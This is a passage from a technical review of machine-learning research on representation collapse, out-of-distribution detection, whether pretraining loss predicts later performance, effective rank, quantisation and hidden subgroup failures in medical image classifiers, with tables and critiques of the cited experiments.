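where $K$ contains the similarity of every pair of training vectors, from 0 for distant vectors to 1 for identical ones, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. For two vectors with similarity $k$, the determinant is $(1+\sigma^2)^2 - k^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, the penalty falls from 0.02 for distant vectors to −3.9 for identical ones, so the network can lower it by moving training vectors together. A network that flattens its activation space to do this may flatten unfamiliar inputs onto the training examples as well. In an illustration with points on a plane, the network mapped the whole plane almost onto a line,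 and a point far from both classes ended up among the training data.

The remedy is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

$$a\,\|x_1 - x_2\| \le \|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le b\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

A lower limit on the distance between two outputs, relative to the distance between their inputs, prevents different inputs from merging. Van Amersfoort and colleagues combined skip connections with a cap on how much each layer can stretch distances. If a block computes $x + g(x)$ and $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c < 1$, two outputs are at least $(1-c)$ times as far apart as their inputs.

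Researchers trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the classifiers' uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. SV-DKL and GPDNN are two versions of a Gaussian-process readout.

| Readout | Network | Distance constraint | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | VGG-19 | No | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| GPDNN | VGG-19 | No | 93.7% | 0.876 |
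| Ordinary softmax | Wide ResNet | No | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet | Yes | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | Wide ResNet | Yes | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Five softmax networks combined | Wide ResNet | No | 96.6% | 0.967 |

The first classifier was 93.6% accurate but no better than chance at detecting house numbers. Testing on held-out CIFAR-10 images could not have revealed this failure. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that the likelihood of ordinary test data is not a useful comparison when features have collapsed.

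The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the team changed the architecture at the same time. A Wide ResNet without the constraint already reached 0.932, so much of the improvement probably came from the architecture. The theoretical guarantee also doesn't apply to the trained networks, because the team let each layer stretch distances up to threefold, and the argument for the lower limit requires that factor, $c$, to be below 1. The team also acknowledges that the layers that reduce image size can still merge inputs.

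In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) trained a classifier on house numbers and showed it CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. The classifier confidently labeled these images as digits because their score vectors lay close to those of real digits.

Frosst and colleagues discourage tight class clusters in the hidden layers. For each example, they compute the probability of picking a neighbour of the same class when nearer neighbours are more likely to be picked. Training lowers that probability while still minimising cross-entropy, so the hidden layers have to group inputs by something other than class. In a two-dimensional plot of the resulting scores, the CIFAR-10 images formed a separate cluster. The best run's accuracy on house numbers was 88.81%, compared with 87.63% for ordinary training. The plot is encouraging,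 but they report no detection score for this pair of datasets.

Frosst and colleagues' result can be true alongside Harun and colleagues' finding that stronger neural collapse went with better detection, although the two seem to conflict. Tight clusters of training examples make an unfamiliar input easier to detect only if the network maps it outside those clusters, and their tightness doesn't determine where the network maps it.

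*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the detection method also matters. Methods that compare an input with class centres or decision boundaries worked better on more collapsed representations, while some methods based on gradients or on the overall shape of the data worked better on less collapsed ones. In convolutional networks, the best methods also differed between inputs similar to the training data and very dissimilar ones.

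They then used eight measures of neural collapse, computed on training data, to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network. They fitted the predictor on one architecture and tested it on another. On average, the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best available detector by 55% to 80% less than the strongest single detector did. This comparison favours the predictor, because a user would not know in advance which detector on the shortlist was best.

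### Images that CLIP barely distinguishes

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often receive the picture through CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. If CLIP gives two pictures nearly the same vector, the language model may be unable to tell them apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such pairs and a test built from them.

The team ran two image collections through CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They kept pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote questions about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The test has 150 pairs, with one question for each image, and a model scores a point only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly.

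People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would mean getting about 92% of the pairs right if their errors were independent. Random guessing gets 25% of the pairs right. Every vision-language model tested in late 2023 except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, and LLaVA got only 5.5%. Nearly identical vectors would produce scores this far below chance, because a model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets one right and one wrong, so it never gets the pair right.

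But two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 18 degrees apart, which is enough for a linear readout to separate them. In addition, LLaVA receives 256 vectors for each picture, while the search compared one summary vector per picture. So the pairs show that CLIP places clearly different pictures close together, but they don't prove that CLIP has discarded the difference.

The team sorted the questions into nine types, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and text. They then tested ten CLIP-style networks on matching pictures with descriptions. Larger networks and more training data helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object. Each type had 15 pairs, so one pair changes that type's score by 6.7 percentage points.

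Across the ten networks in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average score on the nine types of pattern is 0.92, although the paper cautions that ImageNet accuracy is not a definitive guide to performance on these patterns. Accuracy would therefore have helped in choosing among these networks, but it gave little indication of how badly all of them would do. The highest average was 39.3%, from a network with 83.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

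To fix the problem, the team gave the language model vectors from both DINOv2 and CLIP, either added together or interleaved. A separate test measures instruction following.

| Model | Image vectors | Pairs right | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| LLaVA | Sum, 75% DINOv2 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| LLaVA | DINOv2 only | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA | Interleaved | 16.7% | 82.8 |
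| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 24.7% | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Interleaved | 28.0% | 82.7 |

Interleaving also doubled the number of vectors, but that doesn't explain the gain, because LLaVA with higher-resolution images and 576 CLIP vectors scored only 6.0%. The test favours DINOv2, because the team had selected pairs that DINOv2 separates well. Other self-supervised networks brought similar improvements, so this bias is less of a concern. The gain was much smaller for LLaVA-1.5, and even the best model in the table was only slightly above chance.

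### Long sequences whose final vectors converge

A language model predicts the next token from a single vector, the last layer's output for the last token. As the text grows, that vector has to summarise more tokens. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that some different long texts produce almost the same vector. Their theorem compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once. If the model's information about position fades with distance, the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer.

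A simplified attention layer that averages all tokens equally shows why. For a 0 followed by $n$ ones, the average is $n/(n+1)$. Adding another 1 changes it by

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

If a network represents a sequence of ones and a single zero by the average of its tokens, adding another one changes the average by 0.0076 when there are ten ones and by about 0.00001 when there are 300. Language models often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has gaps of about 0.004 between neighbouring values just below 1. From 15 ones onwards, the change is smaller than this gap, so many sequences that differ by one token round to the same value. Real models don't average all tokens equally and have many numbers in each vector, so they can distinguish such sequences at greater lengths.

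Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, rows of ones that ended in a single 0 and asked for the last digit. The model began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first and they asked for the first digit. They attribute this to the direction of attention. Each token can pass information only to itself and later tokens, so an early token has many more routes to the final vector than a late one.

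The theorem concerns a repeated last token, so it doesn't directly cover this test, where the final digit differs from the rest. The model did better when the prompt warned that the digit might not be a 1, or when ones and zeros alternated, so length alone did not make the answer unrecoverable.

Gemini 1.5 also had trouble counting. Its errors grew quickly with length, even when Barbero and colleagues asked it to work step by step. On rows of about 100 ones or more, it often answered exactly 100. They suspect that it was estimating instead of counting. That would explain the round number, but a model might estimate whether or not its vectors had converged. They also measured the final vectors in Gemma 7B, a smaller open model, and report that these converge at practical sequence lengths.

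### Models that resemble one another on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers also use "collapse" to describe similarity between different models' representations, rather than two inputs coinciding in one model. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last hidden layers of 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. On materials like those in most of the models' training data, the accurate models arranged the inputs similarly, while the inaccurate ones differed from one another. On larger and unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models predicted poorly, but their representations contained nearly the same information.

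Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models share a representation that lacks important chemical information. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that any two molecules have the same vector in any one model. The representations used about ten dimensions for both the familiar materials and the unfamiliar molecules, so there was no general dimensional collapse. The result also depends on how one measures similarity. The models were more alike on unfamiliar molecules when compared by the overall arrangement of their representations, but more alike on familiar materials when compared by each input's nearest neighbours.

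### Searching for coinciding pairs

The method in *Eyes Wide Shut?* can be used with other kinds of input:

1. Run a large, varied collection through the network under test and through a second network, the reference.
2. Subtract each network's average vector. Otherwise, a large component shared by all inputs can make every pair look similar.
3. Find each input's nearest neighbours in the first network, and keep the pairs that are far apart in the reference. This avoids comparing all pairs, of which a million inputs have about 500 billion.
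4. Have people check whether the difference matters for the intended use. The reference may separate two photographs only because of their lighting.
5. Fit a readout to new examples of the same difference, to check whether the representation lacks the difference or the original system just isn't using it.

The search misses any pair of inputs that both networks represent almost identically, so the choice of reference network matters. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models with the same training data were most alike on familiar materials, and models with the same architecture were most alike on unfamiliar molecules. A good reference should therefore differ from the network under test in both training data and architecture. If detailed labels are available, they can replace the reference, and the search is then for inputs that have different labels but nearly the same representation.

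A search through a collection finds only pairs that the collection contains. To find others, researchers can adjust one image until its vector matches that of another, as Jacobsen and colleagues did with scores instead of vectors. This needs no reference network, but someone still has to judge whether the two images show different things, and the adjusted image may not resemble any input that the network would receive in use. For language models, researchers can use Barbero and colleagues' theorem to choose which pairs to construct, lengthening a repetitive text one token at a time and measuring how far the final vector moves. Once the vectors are identical at the model's numerical precision, the model must give both texts the same next-token probabilities.

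## How far pretraining loss predicts later performance

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. Developers then use it for other tasks, often after fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). Testing every candidate model on every later task would be impractical, so developers mostly compare models by their cross-entropy loss on held-out text. Many papers report this loss as perplexity, which is its exponential.

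Liu and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in accuracy on later tasks, but they used simplified text and had trained some of their models to do badly. Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in practice. Loss predicts later performance well across models that differ greatly in size and training data, but it is less reliable for choosing between similar models, especially if someone will fine-tune them.

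### Many models on one curve

Developers plan large training runs with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from a model's size and its amount of training text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a law that also covers repeated and paraphrased text:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (adjustable weights), $D$ is the number of fresh tokens, and $D'$ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor $\eta$, normally between 0 and 1, is how much a repeated or paraphrased token counts relative to a fresh one. The other letters are fitted constants. With the team's values, a model with 14 million parameters trained on 280 million fresh tokens should have a loss of about 6.8, and one with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion fresh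 tokens should have a loss of about 2.7.

Such a law helps a developer only if models with lower loss are also more capable. Repetition and paraphrasing might weaken that link, since they lower the loss without adding new facts. To check, Qin and colleagues plotted benchmark results against validation loss for models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. The runs fell on a single curve regardless of how they had extended the data, and they concluded that validation loss is enough to predict benchmark performance.

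Some of the outcomes in this comparison are also losses. Small models would score close to chance on benchmarks such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), so the team measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answer. A model that predicts text well in general will probably predict answers well too. The other plot is stronger evidence because it shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension.

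The team also chose the learning rate and weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at every training step) that gave the lowest validation loss. The plot therefore provides little evidence about models with similar losses but very different settings. In other experiments, loss has been a poor predictor of how such models perform later.

### A rank that falls, rises and falls again

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found large changes in representations that the loss curve did not show. They used checkpoints from two families of open language models, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They ran text through each checkpoint, collected the last layer's vector for the last token, and computed the effective rank of these vectors from their variances.

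Loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases:

- **Warmup.** While the learning rate is still rising to its maximum, the vectors collapse onto a few directions. Models from this phase produce repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt.
- **Entropy-seeking.** The vectors spread over more directions, and effective rank grows two- to threefold.
- **Compression-seeking.** Variance concentrates in the strongest directions, and effective rank falls again. The larger OLMo model later went through further rises and falls.

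The phases coincided with different kinds of learning. In Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, the team compared the model's probabilities for each token with phrase frequencies in its training text, using the longest preceding phrase that occurs there. That phrase was five tokens or fewer in 89% of cases. Agreement increased during the entropy-seeking phase and peaked near its end. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering choices, rose suddenly, mostly during compression.

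The loss curve was smooth and did not predict the jump on TriviaQA. But effective rank would have predicted SciQ accuracy less well than loss, because accuracy kept rising while the rank rose and then fell. A model can have the same effective rank at two points in training but very different accuracies. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

The phases also appeared in a small linear network that had more classes than dimensions, with some classes much more common than others. The network first separated the common classes. As its predictions for these classes became more confident, its representations spread out and effective rank rose. It then began to separate the rare classes. It had too few dimensions to give each class its own, so it reused existing directions, and the strongest ones grew fastest. The variance became less even, and effective rank fell.

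The compression phase disappeared when the team made all classes equally common or gave the network enough dimensions. Language models meet both conditions for compression, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

### Directions with little variance

Li and colleagues tested which directions the models need by removing some and measuring accuracy on SciQ. In one test they removed the ten directions with the greatest variance. In others they kept only the top ten or the top 50.

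| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

OLMo-2-7B scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on SciQ, which has four answers per question, when it was restricted to its ten highest-variance directions. Removing those directions lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of what the model needs for these questions therefore lies in lower-variance directions, as did the information about the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' small network.

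Li and colleagues take this as support for measures such as effective rank, which use the variances of all directions rather than only the largest. But effective rank still weights each direction by its share of the variance, so the ten strongest directions can strongly affect it even though removing them barely changed the answers. A direction that the answers depend on may hardly affect it if that direction has little variance.

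### What geometry adds to loss

If geometric measures capture something that loss misses, adding them to loss should improve predictions of later performance. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. It compared ordinary training with five low-rank methods, which save memory by restricting the weights or their updates to fewer directions.

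A method called Fira had the lowest perplexity at every model size. At 350 million parameters, its perplexity was 17.40, compared with 19.43 for ordinary training and 19.58 for another method, CoLA. But CoLA led in several benchmark categories at the two larger sizes.

The team then used linear regression to predict average benchmark results for 90 checkpoints. They fitted the regression to two of the three model sizes and tested it on the third, and did the same holding out one training method at a time. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual results.

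| Predictors | Size held out | Method held out |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight geometric and spectral measures | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Both | 0.913 | 0.895 |

The eight measures came from a set of sixteen. Some of the sixteen describe how quickly loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Others describe the singular values of the weights, or how closely a model's activations resemble those of an ordinarily trained one. On their own, the eight predicted performance much less well than loss did. Adding them to loss raised the squared correlation from about 0.76 to 0.83 when a size was held out.

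Part of that gain may come from how the team chose the measures. They kept those whose correlation with benchmark results had the same sign at all three sizes, so the results for the held-out size had already influenced the choice. The 90 checkpoints also come from only 18 training runs, one for each method and size.

Some of the benchmark scores are noisy too. At 60 million parameters, the standard error on COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, was about five percentage points, and several models scored within one standard error of chance on other tests. The experiment gives modest evidence that geometric measures improve predictions based on loss, and good evidence that they can't replace loss.

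### A rank that follows the training settings

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues are more sceptical about geometry in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026). They trained 108 small language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and varied the amount of text, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix.

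The unembedding matrix is a language model's readout, with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. In these models it has 50,304 rows and between 64 and 768 columns. A low effective rank means that the rows vary mostly along a few directions. Kulkarni and colleagues computed the effective rank from the matrix's singular values and expressed it as a share of the highest possible rank.

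Li and colleagues measured the rank of the representations, so the two teams' results concern different quantities. A harmless change of coordinates can alter either rank. In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, the rank of the unembedding matrix varied widely, while the rank of the last-layer representations varied much less. The two ranks showed little correlation.

Models with a higher unembedding rank tended to have a lower loss on text like their training data, with a correlation of −0.70. But adjusting for the training settings shrank the correlation to −0.13, and among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank varied from 40% to 80% of the maximum.

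Batch size strongly affected rank. In a small batch, most of the gradient comes from common tokens, which repeatedly push the rows in similar directions. Larger batches average over more tokens and kept the rank higher, but loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Stronger weight decay also kept the rank high, but the smallest models had their lowest loss with weak decay. Training on more text raised the rank and lowered the loss, which helps explain why the two correlate at all.

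Adjusting for settings may hide a real effect. If a small batch raises the loss partly by lowering the rank, removing the influence of batch size also removes that effect. The adjusted correlation also differed between model sizes, from about zero for the smallest models to −0.48 for the largest. Rank might be more informative in larger models, but this evidence is weak because each size had only 18 models.

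When Kulkarni and colleagues tested the models on computer code, the loss on code rose almost linearly with the loss on ordinary text but had no consistent relation to effective rank. This shows that loss on one kind of text predicts loss on another, but not that it predicts accuracy on other tasks.

Kulkarni and colleagues also examined a failure that earlier research had blamed on low rank. Small Pythia models get worse near the end of pretraining, and in the 14-million-parameter version the unembedding rank drops sharply as this happens. They trained a model that matched this version except in how the attention layers were arranged, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another version, trained on less text with smaller batches, ended with a much lower rank without its loss getting worse. Low rank alone therefore doesn't cause the failure, and the failure is visible in the loss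 anyway.

### A worse loss before fine-tuning and a better model after it

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), some models with a worse pretraining loss did better after fine-tuning. The team varied the strength of weight decay, $\lambda$, during pretraining. After the usual gradient update, which gives new weights $\theta'$, the optimiser subtracts a small multiple of the old weights $\theta$:

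$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta' - \gamma \lambda \theta$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. With $\gamma = 0.001$ and the common default of $\lambda = 0.1$, each step shrinks every weight by 0.01%.

Han and colleagues trained five groups of models with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, varying the weight decay ($\lambda$) within each group. The group with the most training text for its size used OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters, trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Their pretraining loss was 2.6088 with the default weight decay, 2.6208 with $\lambda = 0.3$ and 2.7064 with $\lambda = 1$. After fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems, both models with stronger decay did noticeably better than the default, and $\lambda = 0.3$ was best. In four of the five groups, the best weight decay after fine-tuning was higher than the one that minimised pretraining loss. In the 4-billion-parameter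 group, the same value was best for both.

This is compatible with Qin and colleagues' single curve, because the differences in loss are much smaller. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 percentage points each time loss falls by 1. Reducing the loss from 6.8 to 2.7 would then raise accuracy by 41 points, while the difference between 2.6208 and 2.6088 would change it by about 0.1 point. Almost any other difference between the two models could outweigh that. Han and colleagues also found that a better pretraining loss usually went with better performance after fine-tuning, although each group had at most ten models. A decay of 10 made the pretraining loss much worse, and the benefit appeared only among models with a reasonable loss.

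With stronger decay, linear probes of the model's representations were generally more accurate at every layer, both for the sentiment of film reviews and for the topic of news articles. The gap between training and validation loss also shrank. Either change could help with fine-tuning, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

Weight decay can lower the rank of one matrix and raise that of another. Han and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1 roughly halved the rank of the matrix that determines which tokens attend to each other. In Kulkarni and colleagues' models, stronger weight decay kept the rank of the unembedding matrix high.

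The attention matrix is a product of two weight matrices, which may explain the difference. In a simplified case, the product is a single positive number $s = ab$. Weight decay then acts roughly like a penalty on $a^2 + b^2$, which for a given $s$ is smallest when $a = b$, where it equals $2s$. A penalty proportional to $s$ pushes on small values as hard as on large ones, so weak directions tend to vanish. The unembedding matrix is not a product, so its penalty is roughly $s^2$, which pushes hardest on the largest values and can make the values more even. What low rank implies about a model's quality therefore depends on which matrix is low rank.

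### When the best checkpoint is not the last

Continuing a pretraining run can also lower the loss without improving performance on later tasks. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models pretrained to predict codes for hidden parts of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. It reports that accuracy on later tasks can fall while pretraining loss is still falling.

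A model with 46 million parameters averaged 59.05% across 23 tasks when the team fine-tuned it from epoch 29 of a planned 50, and 57.07% when they fine-tuned it from the last checkpoint they evaluated. They chose epoch 29 because it had the highest average on these same tasks. The best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, so the true decline is probably smaller. Linear probes also did better at epoch 29, which suggests that the decline was not only luck, although the probes used the same tasks.

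How a model is adapted also matters. The EEG team tested 26 pretrained models with both fine-tuning and linear probes. In 80 of the 325 possible pairs, the model that did better with fine-tuning did worse with linear probes, so no single number from pretraining can rank the models correctly for both methods.

Li and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of the smaller OLMo model on a set of conversations. Later checkpoints did better on new conversations from the same set, but their loss on instructions from another source stopped improving or got worse (the paper describes it both ways).

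Fine-tuning can also narrow what a model produces. Li and colleagues tracked a model with 8 billion parameters through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and found that its effective rank fell steadily. After this training, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. The team suggests that the training strengthened solutions the model already favoured and made its attempts less varied.

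Kulkarni and colleagues found that neither pretraining loss nor effective rank reliably predicted the loss after fine-tuning on code. But their fine-tuning learning rate was only 10% below the pretraining rate, which may have erased many of the differences between the original models. The fine-tuned models ended with very similar losses on ordinary text. Models with weak weight decay tended to do best on that text after fine-tuning, the opposite of Han and colleagues' result. However, their models were much smaller, and keeping a low loss on the original text is a different goal from solving new reasoning problems.

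### What each experiment compared

The disagreement becomes smaller when the experiments stand side by side. Sizes are numbers of parameters, in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Experiment | Sizes | Geometry measured | Later outcome | How well loss predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 14M to 600M | None | Benchmarks without fine-tuning | One curve for all runs |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 4M to 75M | Mainly unembedding matrix | Loss on code | Almost linearly |
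| Kulkarni and colleagues | 4M to 75M | Mainly unembedding matrix | Loss after fine-tuning | Not reliably |
| Shivagunde and colleagues | 60M to 350M | Loss surface, weights, activations | Benchmarks without fine-tuning | Correlation of 0.873, or 0.913 with geometry |
| Han and colleagues | 0.5B to 4B | Attention matrices | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Usually, but often missed the best setting |
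| *LaBraM at Scale* | 46M | None | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Missed a decline late in training |

Pretraining loss predicted later performance best when that performance was also measured as a loss, or when the models covered a wide range of sizes and were not fine-tuned. It failed most clearly when used to choose a setting or checkpoint for a single model that would then be fine-tuned. A developer can therefore rely on loss more safely when deciding whether to train a model ten times as large than when deciding which of two similar checkpoints to fine-tune.

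This evidence covers a limited range of model sizes. The experiments that most strongly support loss as a predictor used models with at most 600 million parameters. Han and colleagues tested models with up to 4 billion parameters, and they caution that in very large models with long training, a markedly lower pretraining loss may outweigh the benefits of stronger weight decay.

### A weakness that appears when weights are rounded

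Kulkarni and colleagues did find one failure that was related to low rank and did not show up in the ordinary loss. Quantisation reduces the memory a trained model needs by storing its weights at lower precision, which rounds each one slightly. The team quantised their models with GPTQ, a standard method, and measured the loss again on the same text.

Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, had a good loss despite an extremely low unembedding rank, but their loss became much worse after quantisation. Among the 4-million-parameter models, loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as rank fell. The version trained on the most text, 128 billion tokens, did worse after quantisation than versions trained on less, although more text had improved the loss before quantisation.

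Rounding can do more damage when the effective rank is low. Suppose the rows for two tokens are $(10, 0.1)$ and $(10, -0.1)$. Nearly all of the matrix lies along the first direction, and its effective rank is about 1.06. At full precision, the two tokens can still get different scores, such as 5 and −5 for a representation of $(0, 50)$. If quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, both rows become $(10, 0)$ and the tokens get the same score for every representation. With rows of $(10, 4.1)$ and $(10, -4.1)$, the same rounding would change little.

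The relation weakened in larger models. It held with a few exceptions at 28 million parameters, but at 75 million, loss after quantisation mostly followed loss before it. Across all the models, the correlation between rank and loss, adjusted for training settings, was −0.21 after quantisation and −0.13 before it. Once model size, computation and amount of text were accounted for, rank explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance in quantised loss. An appendix states that the least affected models tended to have a lower rank, which contradicts the main text and the direction of these correlations.

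A low rank is therefore a reason to test a quantised model, but it can't replace the test. The test needs no labels or new text, because a developer can quantise the model and compute the same validation loss again. If people will run the model at lower precision, the second loss is more relevant than the first.

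## Tests that change the inputs

Some tests change a network's inputs, or sort them into new groups, so that a distinction the network hasn't learned or doesn't use leads to wrong answers. Unlike quantising a model and recomputing its loss on the same data, these tests leave the network unchanged.

### Groups that nobody labelled

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, and the groups that matter may not have any. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in diagnosis in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use the term "hidden stratification" for when a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions, and a model can do badly on one of them without much effect on its overall score.

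The clearest example is pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on an X-ray. In the test set, 80% of the X-rays with pneumothorax also showed a drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain, 0.77 on cases without one, and 0.87 overall. Its positive predictions were right 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there wasn't. The patients without a drain are the untreated ones, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

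(If both groups were compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be the average of the two weighted by group size, or about 0.91. The reported 0.87 therefore probably comes from a slightly different set of images or labels.)

These tests keep the network and the images the same and change only how the images are grouped. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find the groups. The first is to list the subtypes in advance and have a specialist label the test set by subtype, so it can't reveal a subtype that nobody listed. On hip X-rays, a model that found 98.1% of all fractures found only 91.1% of those in one rare location and 90.0% of the subtle ones.

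The second way is to look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains. However, a rare but serious condition may produce too few errors to reveal a pattern. The third way is to cluster the network's representations and compare error rates between clusters. For pneumothorax, drains were present in 84% of a low-error cluster and 17% of a high-error one, so a person comparing them would probably see the difference. The same method failed on bone X-rays because metal hardware, which made abnormal cases much easier to detect, was almost equally common in both clusters.

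### Letting a program find the groups

Clustering a network's own representations can miss some of its failures. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) point out in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that training teaches a network to ignore some differences between images. If the network makes errors because it ignores a difference, its representations may not contain that difference, in which case clustering them can't reveal it.

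One solution is to use representations from a different network. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) sorted medical images into 15 groups using CLIP's vectors and the predictions of the classifier they were testing. They formed the groups on validation images and measured accuracy on test images.

To check the method, the researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, both more common on images with the disease. They treated one mark as known and the other as hidden. In the test set, each mark appeared on half the images with the disease and half of those without it. Grouping images by the known mark missed a much larger accuracy gap caused by the hidden mark, but the automatic groups recovered it.

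On unaltered chest X-rays, accuracy was around 90% for most of the automatic groups but below 60% for some. Grouping by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal any group with accuracy that low. On skin lesions, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant images with 5% accuracy, so the classifier must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant. Because the grouping used the classifier's predictions, this group may be mainly a collection of false alarms and not a distinct kind of lesion.

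Halimi and colleagues grouped chest X-rays by the balance of coarse shading and fine detail in each image, without using learned representations. AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and label mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. But this comparison pooled X-rays from four collections, and the balance may partly reveal which collection an image came from. AUC also varied between groups within single collections, which is better evidence. AUC was often much lower for the images with the most unusual balance, though in a few cases it was higher.

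Another approach is to predict the missing attributes from the image. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate properties such as age band and image quality, and corrected the estimates using a small set of images with true records. On skin lesions, retraining only the readout gave a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 68.7% but a worst-group accuracy of 26.8%. Using the estimated groups to guide training raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 combinations of method and dataset, but lowered balanced accuracy in four of them.

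The more groups a program examines, the lower the worst score will be by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of 15 groups of 50 test images. The standard deviation of each measured accuracy is 4.2 percentage points, so the lowest of the 15 will typically be about 83%. Researchers should confirm a surprisingly low score on new images. When groups are very small, the score may not even help researchers choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that accuracy averaged over groups on validation data was consistently too high and sometimes led to the wrong training settings.

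### Removing, randomising or reversing a shortcut

Researchers who suspect that a network uses a particular shortcut can test for it more directly by changing the shortcut and leaving the core feature alone. They can remove the shortcut, randomise it so that it no longer predicts the label, or reverse it so that it predicts the wrong one. Each change gives different information. The table shows the accuracy of four idealised classifiers on a task with two equally common labels, where the core feature always predicts the correct label.

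| What the classifier uses | Shortcut removed | Shortcut randomised | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shortcut | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both, with more weight on the shortcut | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Both, with more weight on the core feature | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the core feature | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the shortcut gives the lowest accuracy, but it can't distinguish a classifier that ignores the core feature from one in which the shortcut outweighs that feature. Removing the shortcut can distinguish them, as the birds on grey backgrounds showed. None of the three accuracies distinguishes the last two classifiers, so researchers have to look at the raw scores, which still change with the shortcut in the third classifier.

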